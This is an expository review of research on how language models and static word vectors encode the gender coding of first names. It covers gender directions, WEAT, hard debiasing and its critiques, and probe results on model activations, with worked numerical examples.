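# Gender-Coded Names in Language Models: Internal Representations and Their Bearing on Bias

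## Names, vectors and what counts as bias

Large language models learn from their training text that some first names belong mostly to women and others mostly to men. Researchers can recover this information from the numbers a model computes when it processes a name, and changing the name can change what the model writes. For example, in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a short biography of a sports enthusiast who writes daily devotional books for fans, with the pronouns blanked out, and asked for the person's occupation. The model answered "pastor", the correct label, when the name was Luis and "journalist" when it was Alejandra.

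The second answer has some support in the text, which does describe a writer, and An and colleagues call the example anecdotal. Still, only the name differed. The answer may have changed because most people named Alejandra are women, or because of something else about the name. If gender was the cause, the model must encode that information in some form, but showing that the change was unfair to anyone requires a further argument.

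### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name like Mary is usually one token, while a rare name may be split into several. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries.

The vectors then pass through the model's 32 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at one word can include information from a name several words back. A small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the incoming vector and passes on the sum. The vectors at each stage are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the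 vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

In models that generate text this way, information flows only forwards. *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English* (Gautam, 2026) describes their training task as predicting each token from the words to its left. In the sentence "We met Jordan, a nurse, before Jordan moved away", both mentions of Jordan start from the same looked-up vector. The activations at the first mention cannot reflect the word "nurse", which comes later, but those at the second mention can, and the two vectors diverge as the layers mix in context.

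A model has no single vector for Jordan, so researchers who want one have to construct it. An and colleagues collected 240 Wikipedia sentences that contained 24 different names, put each of 470 first names into every sentence, and averaged the resulting vectors for each name. This average reflects how the model represents a name in encyclopedic prose, which may differ from how it represents the same name in a cover letter.

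### Directions and projections

The individual entries of an activation vector rarely mean anything by themselves, so treating the vector as a point in space and looking for directions is usually more informative. A gender direction is a direction in activation space along which texts or words coded female and male differ most. Researchers commonly estimate one from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", then measure how far a name's vector lies along it.

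Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the gender direction be g = (0.6, 0.8), with the positive end female. Its length is 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose name A has the vector (2, 1) and name B has the vector (−1, −2). The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

A · g = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

B · g = (−1) × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −2.2

Because g has length 1, the dot product equals the projection, which is the signed distance the vector extends along g. For a direction of any other length, dividing the dot product by that length gives the projection. Name A extends 2.0 towards the female end and name B extends 2.2 towards the male end. The sign is a convention, so reversing g would flip the signs of both scores without changing the model.

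Projecting a name's vector onto g discards most of the vector. Moving 2.0 units along g gives the point (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting this from name A's vector leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with g. That remainder can contain whatever else the model has computed about the name. A third name with the vector (4, −0.5) also scores 2.0, though it is some distance from A. Two names with equal gender scores may therefore differ in every other respect, and they have many more ways to differ in 4,096 dimensions than in two.

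### Which names count as gender-coded

A gender-coded name is a first name held mostly by women (female-coded) or mostly by men (male-coded). Most work in English takes the proportions from US data. The Social Security Administration's *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications* lists the number of children with each name by sex and year of birth, from 1880 on. A name's female share is the number of girls with the name divided by the number of all children with it.

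The shares that An and colleagues report for some of their names show the range:

| Name | Female share (%) |
|---|---|
| Luis | 0.53 |
| Logan | 7.37 |
| Dakota | 29.73 |
| Jerre | 43.70 |
| Ivory | 59.32 |
| Bonnie | 98.78 |
| Alejandra | 99.00 |

No natural cutoff separates gender-coded names from ambiguous ones. When An and colleagues need a binary label, they split the names at 50%, which puts Jerre in the same class as Luis. For finer analysis, they sort their 470 names into ten bands. The two outermost bands, below 2% and above 98%, hold 221 names, while only 52 names fall between 25% and 75%. This is partly because the names also had to be frequent and typical of one racial or ethnic group, and few ambiguous names met both conditions. Results about strongly coded names are therefore based on far more names than results about ambiguous ones like Dakota.

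The agency lists the limits of these counts in its *Background information for popular names*. They cover only births in the United States, and many people born before 1937 never applied for a Social Security card. The agency does not edit the records, so the sex on file may be wrong, and it withholds the rarest names for privacy. It also counts different spellings, such as Caitlin and Kaitlyn, as separate names. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, point out that statistics based on baby names and sex assigned at birth cannot be used to study names people choose for themselves, or fairness towards transgender and nonbinary people.

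### Names as stand-ins for gender

Researchers use names as stand-ins for gender mainly because names are easy to change. If a researcher replaces Luis with Alejandra, the qualifications and wording stay the same, so a systematic difference in the output must come from the name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) connects this design with a 2004 labour-market experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used fictitious résumés with racially suggestive names and found substantially different callback rates. Names also appear in the text people give models in practice. A résumé, for example, almost always has a name at the top but seldom states the applicant's gender.

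*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) makes a serious and detailed case against inferring gender from names. A name does not determine a person's gender. Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Alex is not associated with a single gender in the United States or Canada, and many Chinese names lose their gender association when written in Roman letters. People also change their names, sometimes because the old one implied the wrong gender.

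The errors are also uneven across genders. If a program labels every name it has no data on as male, it is right about the men in that group and wrong about everyone else. Leaving out the doubtful names creates a different bias, because the remaining people are no longer a fair sample. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which compares language models with older name-classification tools, describes how a model can look more accurate than it is by labeling only the easy names, which every tool gets right, and skipping the doubtful ones.

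Names signal more than gender, which would be another difficulty even if every Alejandra were a woman. In *AgentFairBench*, a test of models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) concede that names which signal race also signal social class and familiarity, and that any gap they measure is a response to all of these together. Names also signal age because naming fashions change, and *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for age bias with popular names from the 1980s and the 2010s. Nationality matters too, as Andrea shows. Models even respond to properties that have little to do with people, such as how often a name occurs in text and how many tokens it breaks into.

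Luis and Alejandra are both Spanish names, which removes one obvious confound, but they may well differ in several of these other ways. Using many names for each gender helps because accidental differences tend to average out, but it doesn't help with a trait that correlates with gender across the whole list. If the female-coded names in a study were on average more old-fashioned than the male-coded ones, a larger sample of the same kind would have the same problem.

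Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the way a prompt signals a user's group affects measured bias. They asked models for medical, salary and legal advice and indicated the user's race or gender by a first name, an earlier conversation or a plain description (for race, also by dialect). The estimated gaps between groups changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the cue. A gap found with names is therefore primarily a finding about names, and other evidence is needed to extend it to gender signaled in other ways.

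The usual reply to the first objection is to narrow the claim. A model may treat Marius as male whether or not a given Marius is a man, and one can study that association without endorsing it. Gautam and colleagues themselves consider it legitimate to show that a model associates Marius with "he", but unacceptable to present findings about real people based on their names alone. An and colleagues take the same position. They train a classifier to predict a name's gender from activations in order to check that their gender direction works, and they discourage anyone from using it to assign gender to people.

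This reply seems right, and it covers most of the research on internal representations, which studies the model itself. Researchers can then use official name statistics to measure what the model has learned, without implying that it ought to match them. But the reply deals only with mistakes about people. It doesn't solve the bundle problem, because a study of a model's perception still has to show that the model is responding to gender and not to age or class.

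### Factual and stereotypical gender

Some English words, such as "sister", include gender in their meaning. Veloso and Schütze (2026) call this factual gender in *GKnow*, a collection of test sentences about gender. They contrast it with stereotypical gender, the association of a word such as "nurse" or "pilot" with women or men when the word's meaning includes neither. A model that continues "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" has used the language correctly, but the same continuation after "The nurse is nice, isn't" rests on a stereotype.

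Names are neither clearly factual nor clearly stereotypical markers of gender, since the name Mary does not by definition refer to a woman. Veloso and Schütze follow earlier work in treating names as factual gender, while acknowledging that this assumption can be inaccurate for particular people. The convention is reasonable for Mary but poor for Jerre. It also applies only to some predictions from a name. Predicting "she" from Mary counts as factual, but predicting "nurse" counts as stereotypical because the word "nurse" is itself stereotypically associated with women.

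The distinction matters for attempts to remove bias. Erasing all gender information from a model might stop it from assuming that nurses are women, but might also leave it unable to choose a pronoun for "sister". A model with both changes would still pass a test that used only sentences about nurses.

### Encoded, used, unfair

There are two main kinds of bias score. Researchers compute internal measures from vectors or activations, for instance from projections onto a gender direction, and output measures from what the model writes or decides, such as a pronoun, a salary figure or a rejected application. Researchers call these intrinsic and extrinsic measures, though not consistently. Gautam classes a system's association between surgeons and "he" as intrinsic and reserves "extrinsic" for harms in an application, while Veloso and Schütze treat the probability of the word "she" as an extrinsic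 metric. If the distinction is whether a score comes from activations or from output, word probabilities are output measures, even when no user would see them.

*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) notes that studies comparing the two kinds of score have not always found a correlation, which has led some researchers to doubt that internal measures are useful. Part of the problem is that people use a single score to answer three different questions: whether the model encodes a name's gender, whether it uses that information in a given task, and whether that use is unfair.

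Encoding is the easiest to establish. If a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can tell female-coded from male-coded names that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about gender coding. That does not show that later parts of the model use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a philosophical standard, the "use criterion" of Harding (2023), under which activations represent a property only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform the task at hand. The paper objects that tying every claim about representation to a task makes such claims much less general. For names the restriction looks sensible, because a model could easily use gender when choosing a pronoun but not when estimating a salary.

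If a model summarises a letter from someone called Mary and writes "she asks for a refund", it has encoded the name's gender and used it, and in most cases nobody objects. Suppose the same model gives Mary's résumé a lower score than an identical résumé from John. If gender is the reason, the model has again encoded and used the same information, perhaps with the same internal components, but this use is unfair because gender should not affect the score. Tonneau and colleagues define bias in a similar way, as a difference between groups in a setting where group membership should not affect the outcome. Whether gender should affect a résumé score is a judgement about hiring, which measuring activations cannot settle.

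The summary can also be harmful. If the letter comes from an Italian man called Andrea, "she" gets his gender wrong, and a cautious system would have written "the customer".

People can also disagree about whether a use is unfair, as with the biography of the sports enthusiast. About 24% of the pastors' biographies in that experiment's dataset are of women, so a female-coded name is weak evidence against "pastor", and a defender could say that the model was only following the probabilities. As a result, it will misclassify female pastors more often than male pastors with the same biography. That may be acceptable to someone who wants the most correct answers, but not to someone who wants equal error rates. Researchers have no agreed standard for settling this. Gautam observes that the field defines fairness sometimes as parity and sometimes as equity, usually between groups but at times between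 individuals.

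## Gender in word vectors, 2016 to 2020

Before today's language models existed, researchers began measuring gender in static word vectors, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every sentence. Most of the vectors came from word2vec and GloVe, two programs that give similar vectors to words that tend to appear near the same words in the training text. Later work adopted many of these researchers' tools.

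A researcher can look up a name's static vector directly, without averaging over hundreds of sentences as An and colleagues had to do. But a single vector covers every meaning of a word. The vector for May combines the name with the month and the verb, and the vector for Virginia partly represents the US state. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, removed such names before analysing the rest.

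### A gender direction from ten word pairs

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked with word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News articles. Earlier researchers had noticed that the difference between two vectors often captures a relation between the words. For example,

man − woman ≈ king − queen

so simple arithmetic solves the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to x". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with "homemaker".

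A single word pair is an unreliable measure of gender, partly because "man" can also mean humankind and appears in exclamations such as "oh man". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gave ten difference vectors. These would all point the same way if the words in each pair differed only in gender, but they did so only roughly. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for more of the ten differences than any other. This first component accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other component. They scaled it to length 1 and used it as their gender direction, g.

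One of the ten pairs, Mary–John, consists of names. The researchers asked crowd workers for words with gender in their definition, such as "waitress", and words with a stereotypical gender, such as "sewing". They then checked whether each word lay closer to the expected member of each pair. With she–he, 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones were classified correctly. With Mary–John, the figure was 75% for the definitional words, the lowest of the ten pairs, but 87% for the stereotypical ones. This is one pair tested on two lists of 100 words, so it is only a hint that names are tied more closely to stereotypes than to definitions.

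Projecting a word's vector onto a gender direction gives the word a score. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". The scores had a moderate rank correlation (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, so the projection also reflects things other than the stereotypes people report. Occupation scores from word2vec and GloVe had a rank correlation of 0.81, so the pattern was not specific to one program.

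Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the possible harm with a hypothetical search engine that uses word vectors to rank web pages. If two computer science students had pages that were identical except for the names John and Mary, the engine would rank John's page first, because computer science terms lie closer to male names.

### Neutralise, then equalise

The same paper introduced a way to remove the association, which later researchers call hard debiasing. Its first step, neutralising, subtracts from a word's vector whatever part of it lies along g:

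w′ = w − (w · g) g

For name A in the background section, this leaves the remainder found there, A′ = (0.8, −0.6). For name B, it leaves

B′ = (−1, −2) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, −0.24)

Both new vectors have a dot product of zero with g, so both names would count as neutral on a measure based on g. But the vectors still differ in length: A′ has length 1 and B′ has length 0.4. If female-coded names generally left long remainders and male-coded names short ones, anyone could still tell the two groups apart by length.

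Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescaled each neutralised vector to length 1. In this two-dimensional example, rescaling would make A′ and B′ identical, because only one line is perpendicular to g. In 300 dimensions, the words can still differ in the 299 dimensions perpendicular to g.

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather. It replaces the parts of the two vectors that lie outside g with their average, ν, and then places the words symmetrically on either side:

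grandmother = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g

grandfather = ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g

Equalising "grandmother" and "grandfather" makes any neutralised word exactly as close to one as to the other, so "babysit" is no longer closer to "grandmother". Equalising can also destroy useful distinctions. For example, English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one.

To test the result, the researchers generated the 150 best analogies to she–he before and after hard debiasing and showed them to crowd workers. The share that most workers judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to x", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed.

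Hard debiasing needs a list of gender-specific words, such as "queen", that it should not neutralise. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to help choose 218 such words, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the longer list contained "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They also counted how many of the original strong analogies survived debiasing, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated new ones. Hard debiasing with the extended list kept 80.0% of the gender-biased analogies and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones. With a better rule for choosing words, the same projection kept 36.7% of the biased analogies and 94.9% of the appropriate ones.

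Dictionaries do not help with first names. Bolukbasi and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because their main analysis kept only lower-case words. In *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*, Kumar, Bhotia and colleagues (2020) exempted names from their debiasing method, reasoning that names hold important gender information. This in effect treats a name's gender as factual, as Veloso and Schütze later did, and leaves in place any stereotypes about those names encoded in their vectors.

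### The Word Embedding Association Test

A direction describes one word at a time. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which many researchers use to compare whole groups of words. The test adapts the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. People are quicker when a pairing matches an association they already have, such as flowers with pleasant words. WEAT replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

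Their test of gender and careers used four lists of eight words, all from an earlier psychological study:

- Male names (X): John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill
- Female names (Y): Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna
- Career words (A): executive, management, professional, corporation, salary, office, business, career
- Family words (B): home, parents, children, family, cousins, marriage, wedding, relatives

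Each name w gets a score for how much closer it lies to the career words than to the family words:

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with A − mean cosine of w with B

The effect size d then compares the two groups of names:

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all names)

A calculation with four names and invented cosines shows how this works.

| Name | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s |
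|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Paul | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Amy | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Lisa | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The male names average 0.08 and the female names −0.08, a difference of 0.16. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.082, so d is about 1.94. To judge whether chance could produce this difference, the test splits the same names into two equal groups every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four names allow only six splits, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-six chance of arising at random. Sixteen names allow 12,870 splits, which lowers that chance to one in 12,870.

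Using the real lists, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 1.81 with GloVe vectors (p < 0.001) and 1.89 with word2vec vectors. The human version of the test had an effect size of 0.72, but the researchers warn against comparing it with their results because the "subjects" in their version are words, not people.

Another reason for caution is that a high effect size means only that the two groups of names barely overlap in their scores, not that any name has a strong tie to careers or families. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) mention in a footnote to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the same work, that the effect size cannot exceed 2.0, so 1.81 is close to the maximum. The effect size is also independent of scale. If every s in the table were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would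 shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.94.

A second experiment in the same paper is more informative about encoding. Caliskan and colleagues took 50 names that both women and men have, such as Kelly, Jamie and Jordan, and measured how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of women among people with each name in the 1990 US census. So the vectors reflected the degree of gender coding, not just two classes, even among ambiguous names, which many later studies have too few of.

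### How the test can overestimate bias

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can show an association where the training text has none. In their first proof, the cause is word frequency. A vector's length depends on how often the word occurs, and cosine similarity divides by length. A word that is equally associated with two others in the text can therefore have unequal cosines with them if one of those two is more common. This matters little for "man" and "woman", which are about equally frequent, but career and family words don't form natural pairs of similar frequency.

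The second proof shows that when each group contains only one word, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' scores. The numerator of d is that difference, and the standard deviation is exactly half its size. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to obtain contradictory results. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when measured against "masculine" and "feminine", with d = 2.0, but more female when measured against "woman" and "man", again with the maximum effect.

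The demonstration is effective, but it doesn't overturn the result for names. Caliskan and colleagues used eight male and eight female names and took their lists from psychologists, so they could not tailor the words to the outcome. The frequency problem applies to their test, but it would largely cancel out if male and female names were about equally similar to the two lists overall. It therefore seems more likely to have distorted the gap than to have created it.

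As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed projecting a word's vector onto a gender direction without dividing by the vector's length. For one type of word2vec model, they could also calculate the score a word would get if the vectors matched the training text's statistics exactly. Negative scores mean female, and "nurse" scored −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the vectors. A random sample of 200 neutral words was, on average, no more gendered in the vectors than in the text. Training had thus strengthened some stereotypes beyond what the text contained, though the exact figures depend on estimated constants.

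Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT to detect associations in text. Others later used it to predict which systems would behave unfairly, but *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) rejects that use.

### A direction from names alone

In *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, Dev and Phillips (2019) found that many of the words with the largest projections onto a gender direction were first names. They therefore tried building the direction from names alone. Using GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, they averaged the vectors of ten common female names, subtracted the average for ten common male names, and scaled the result to length 1. They left out ambiguous names such as Hope. The method suits names because it doesn't need matched pairs, and Amy is not the opposite of John in the way that "she" is the opposite of "he".

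The dot product between this direction and the one from word pairs was 0.809. Both have length 1, so this is also their cosine, and the angle between them is about 36 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions would typically have a dot product within about 0.06 of zero. The name and word-pair directions therefore point largely the same way but are not interchangeable. Part of the difference may come from other information in names, since Dev and Phillips also used names to find directions for ethnicity and age.

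They also used the names direction for debiasing. Unlike Bolukbasi and colleagues, they removed it from every word in the vocabulary, with no list of exceptions. On the career and family test, the effect size fell from 1.62 to 1.22, the same as with hard debiasing.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that names matter. Before training the vectors, Dev and Phillips randomly swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she" in the Wikipedia text half of the time, using a list of 75 pairs. They left the names alone. They then ranked a list of professions by similarity to the male words and again by similarity to the female words, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that gender made no difference to the order. Swapping raised the correlation from 0.798 to 0.983 for gendered words but lowered it from 0.832 to 0.714 for names. Evidently,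 balancing the gendered words in a text does not remove the gender associations a model learns for names such as John and Amy.

Other researchers found gender in name vectors without using any gendered words. Swinger and colleagues sorted first names from the Social Security Administration's records into 12 clusters using only the similarity of their vectors. The clusters differed in gender, but also in race and age, and one consisted of evidently Israeli names. *What's in a Name?* (2019) reports a similar result for people in a collection of online biographies, even with each person's first and last names combined into one vector. In both studies gender was mixed with other traits, so the bundle problem also appears in name vectors.

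The idea that names carry their own gender bias persisted in later work on contextual embeddings. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) compares two changes meant to weaken the link between professions and gender. Masking stereotypically male and female names worked slightly better than removing gendered words, but neither change eliminated the link.

### What hard debiasing leaves behind

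In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) raised the most influential objection to hard debiasing. They accepted that the method sets the projection onto the gender direction to zero, but asked whether gender could still be recovered from the rest of the vector.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without seeing any labels, to divide the words into two clusters. With the original vectors, the clusters matched the words' gender bias with 99.9% accuracy. After hard debiasing, the accuracy was still 92.5%, compared with about 50% for random grouping.

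In a second experiment, they trained a classifier, essentially a probe, on 1,000 debiased vectors to predict the direction of each word's original bias. It was right for 88.88% of 4,000 other words, compared with 98.25% before debiasing.

Neutralising moves "nurse", "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" in much the same way, leaving most distances between them nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is therefore still close to the other three words, even though it is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues had described a similar effect, which they called indirect bias. They found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They had no systematic measure of how much of this bias survived their method.

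The theory agrees with the experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, projection makes a word's vector unbiased with respect to the word pairs that define the removed directions, but the proof does not extend to other pairs. A vector that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman", or the reverse, because the difference between the vectors for the second pair need not be parallel to the difference for the first.

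The result was the same for names. When Gonen and Goldberg repeated the career and family test on the debiased vectors with the same 16 names, the association was still highly significant. Swinger and colleagues had already found that names in Bolukbasi and colleagues' debiased vectors formed clusters with strong gender differences, although the most gendered clusters had far fewer significant associations with other words than before debiasing.

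How much gender information remains after debiasing depends on the vectors and the procedure, so the 92.5% figure does not hold in general. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, ran a similar clustering test and found lower accuracy after hard debiasing, 79.8% for word2vec and 68.1% for GloVe on their largest set of words. They suspected that word frequency was distorting the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained the vectors, the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, but the difference between "man" and "woman" changed by only 1.8%. Removing a component related to frequency before hard debiasing lowered clustering accuracy to 56.7% for word2vec and 59.5% for GloVe, not far from chance.

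Even so, the link between names and careers remained. In the GloVe vectors, the effect size was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after the improved method. It was also 1.55 when Wang and colleagues neutralised every word, including names. Effect size does not depend on scale, so the association could have become much weaker without changing these numbers. But the male names were still reliably closer to the career words than the female names were, which the clustering test had barely shown.

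A word vector that scores zero on one gender direction may therefore still contain gender information that other methods can detect. The same is true of a zero score on the gender directions that researchers now compute in the activations of current models. Later erasure methods remove many directions instead of one, but they may also leave gender information behind. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) reports that after one such method, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries still recovered words' original gender labels with 75% accuracy.

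That paper also complicates the case against debiasing. Gender was easy to recover from the vectors that Kumar and colleagues had debiased, yet those vectors did well on several tests of gender bias, including one that required a system to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Removing all traces of gender may be unnecessary for many practical purposes, or the available tests may be unable to detect the harm that the remaining traces do. Clustering and classification cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because they measure what the vectors encode, not what a system does with that information.

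## Reading a name's gender from a model's activations

Language models can tell female-coded names from male-coded ones, almost perfectly when the names are common and strongly coded. The simplest way to test this is to ask them. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) asked four large models whether each name on a list of clearly gendered names belonged to a man or a woman. The models classified 98% to 100% of the names correctly.

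A model that correctly answers a question about a name's gender must work out the name's gender coding somewhere between input and output. But the answer doesn't show whether the model also does this when nobody asks. To find out, researchers examine the activations by projecting those for names onto a gender direction, training a probe, or searching the features of a sparse autoencoder.

### A gender direction built without names

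An and colleagues built gender directions for four open models. They started from the ten word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues but dropped Mary–John, because a direction made partly from names would be a poor test of names.

To get one vector per word for the other nine pairs, such as she–he and daughter–son, they collected 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each word, swapped in its partner to get matching sentences, and averaged each word's activations over 6,000 contexts. "She" and "he" therefore appeared in the same sentences, so differences in topic between sentences about women and sentences about men cancelled out.

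Next, they subtracted each pair's midpoint from its two vectors and applied principal component analysis. Nine pairs can differ in at most nine independent directions, so if the pairs shared no gender direction, each component might account for about 11% of the variation. The first component accounted for 32% to 42%, depending on the model. With pairs of unrelated words, such as book–vase, the share fell much more gradually from one component to the next.

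To test the direction, An and colleagues used the averaged activations of their 470 names, labeled female or male by the 50% cutoff. They trained a classifier on 70% of the names and tested it on the other 30%. The classifier received either the full activation or a single number, the dot product of the activation with one direction. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over five random splits.

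| Model | Full activation | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 75.2 | 50.8 | 47.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0 | 67.8 | 58.4 | 55.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6 | 80.6 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 49.1 | 55.6 |

Of the 470 names, 255 are more than 50% female, so a classifier that always predicted "female" would be right about 54% of the time. The random directions did no better. The first component, which An and colleagues used as their gender direction, classified names about as well as the full activation for Llama and better for OLMo and Phi.

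A single number can predict gender better than the thousands of numbers it comes from, probably because the training set is small. It has only 329 names (70% of 470), while Llama's activations have 4,096 entries. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit the training names perfectly by using accidental patterns that don't hold for new names. A classifier that uses a single number is much less able to do this. The full-activation column is therefore not an upper limit on how much gender information the activations contain.

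Mistral is the exception, since its first component did noticeably worse than the full activation. The analysis of word pairs had also suggested that Mistral needed two components. An and colleagues tried the average of the two, which scored only 51.8%. This was a poor test because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the average could just as easily have been half the difference. Giving the classifier both values would have been more informative.

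An accuracy of 75% is well below the 98% that larger models reach when asked directly. Ambiguous names explain only part of the gap. A classifier that guessed on the 52 names between 25% and 75% female but got all the others right would still score about 94%. Most of the errors must involve names that are fairly clearly gendered in US records. Many of these are probably rare. The list includes names like Yashica, Betzaida and Khoa, which may have appeared too rarely in the training data for a model with a few billion parameters to associate them strongly with a gender.

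### Training a probe on people who state their gender

A probe learns its own direction from labeled examples. The usual kind, logistic regression, multiplies the activation h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability:

s = w · h + b

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The score is the activation's projection onto the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w and shifted by b.

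A probe's weakness is that it will use any difference between the two sets of examples. For instance, many female-coded names in English and Spanish end in "a". A probe trained on names might detect that spelling, or a difference in how old-fashioned the names are, and still do well on new names.

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) avoided this problem by training their probes on explicit statements of gender. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states a gender, a race and a social class, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." The messages covered all combinations of the three attributes equally, so the gender probe could not succeed by detecting race or class. They also described neighbors and other third parties, so the probe had to distinguish the user from other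 people. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages so that the probe would not depend on English wording.

The researchers ran the messages through four models and recorded the activation at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole message. For each model, they trained a separate probe on every layer and kept the best one, which came from layer 20 of 40 in Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and layer 13 of 16 in the much smaller OLMo2-1B.

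They then tested the probes on users who gave only a name, as in "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". They used the 50 most common female and 50 most common male first names in US Census records, each in 25 differently worded messages. They measured the result with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen female-coded example scores higher than a randomly chosen male-coded one.

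Suppose two female-coded names score 2.0 and 0.3, and two male-coded names score −2.2 and 0.5. There are four ways to pair a female-coded name with a male-coded one:

| Female-coded score | Male-coded score | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −2.2 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.3 | −2.2 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | No |

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

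Accuracy is also 75% here if every score above zero counts as female, but the two measures can differ. Adding 3 to all four scores makes them 5.0, 3.3, 0.8 and 3.5. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.75, but every name now counts as female and accuracy falls to 50%. AUC measures how well the scores rank the names, regardless of the cutoff. This suits a probe trained on one kind of message and tested on another, because the change could shift all the scores together.

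For Magistral, the AUC on first names was 0.989, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the pattern was consistent across all four models. This is stronger evidence than a high score from a probe trained on names, because spelling can't explain it. The probe learned its direction from sentences like "I'm a woman", and common female-coded names fell on the same side as those sentences.

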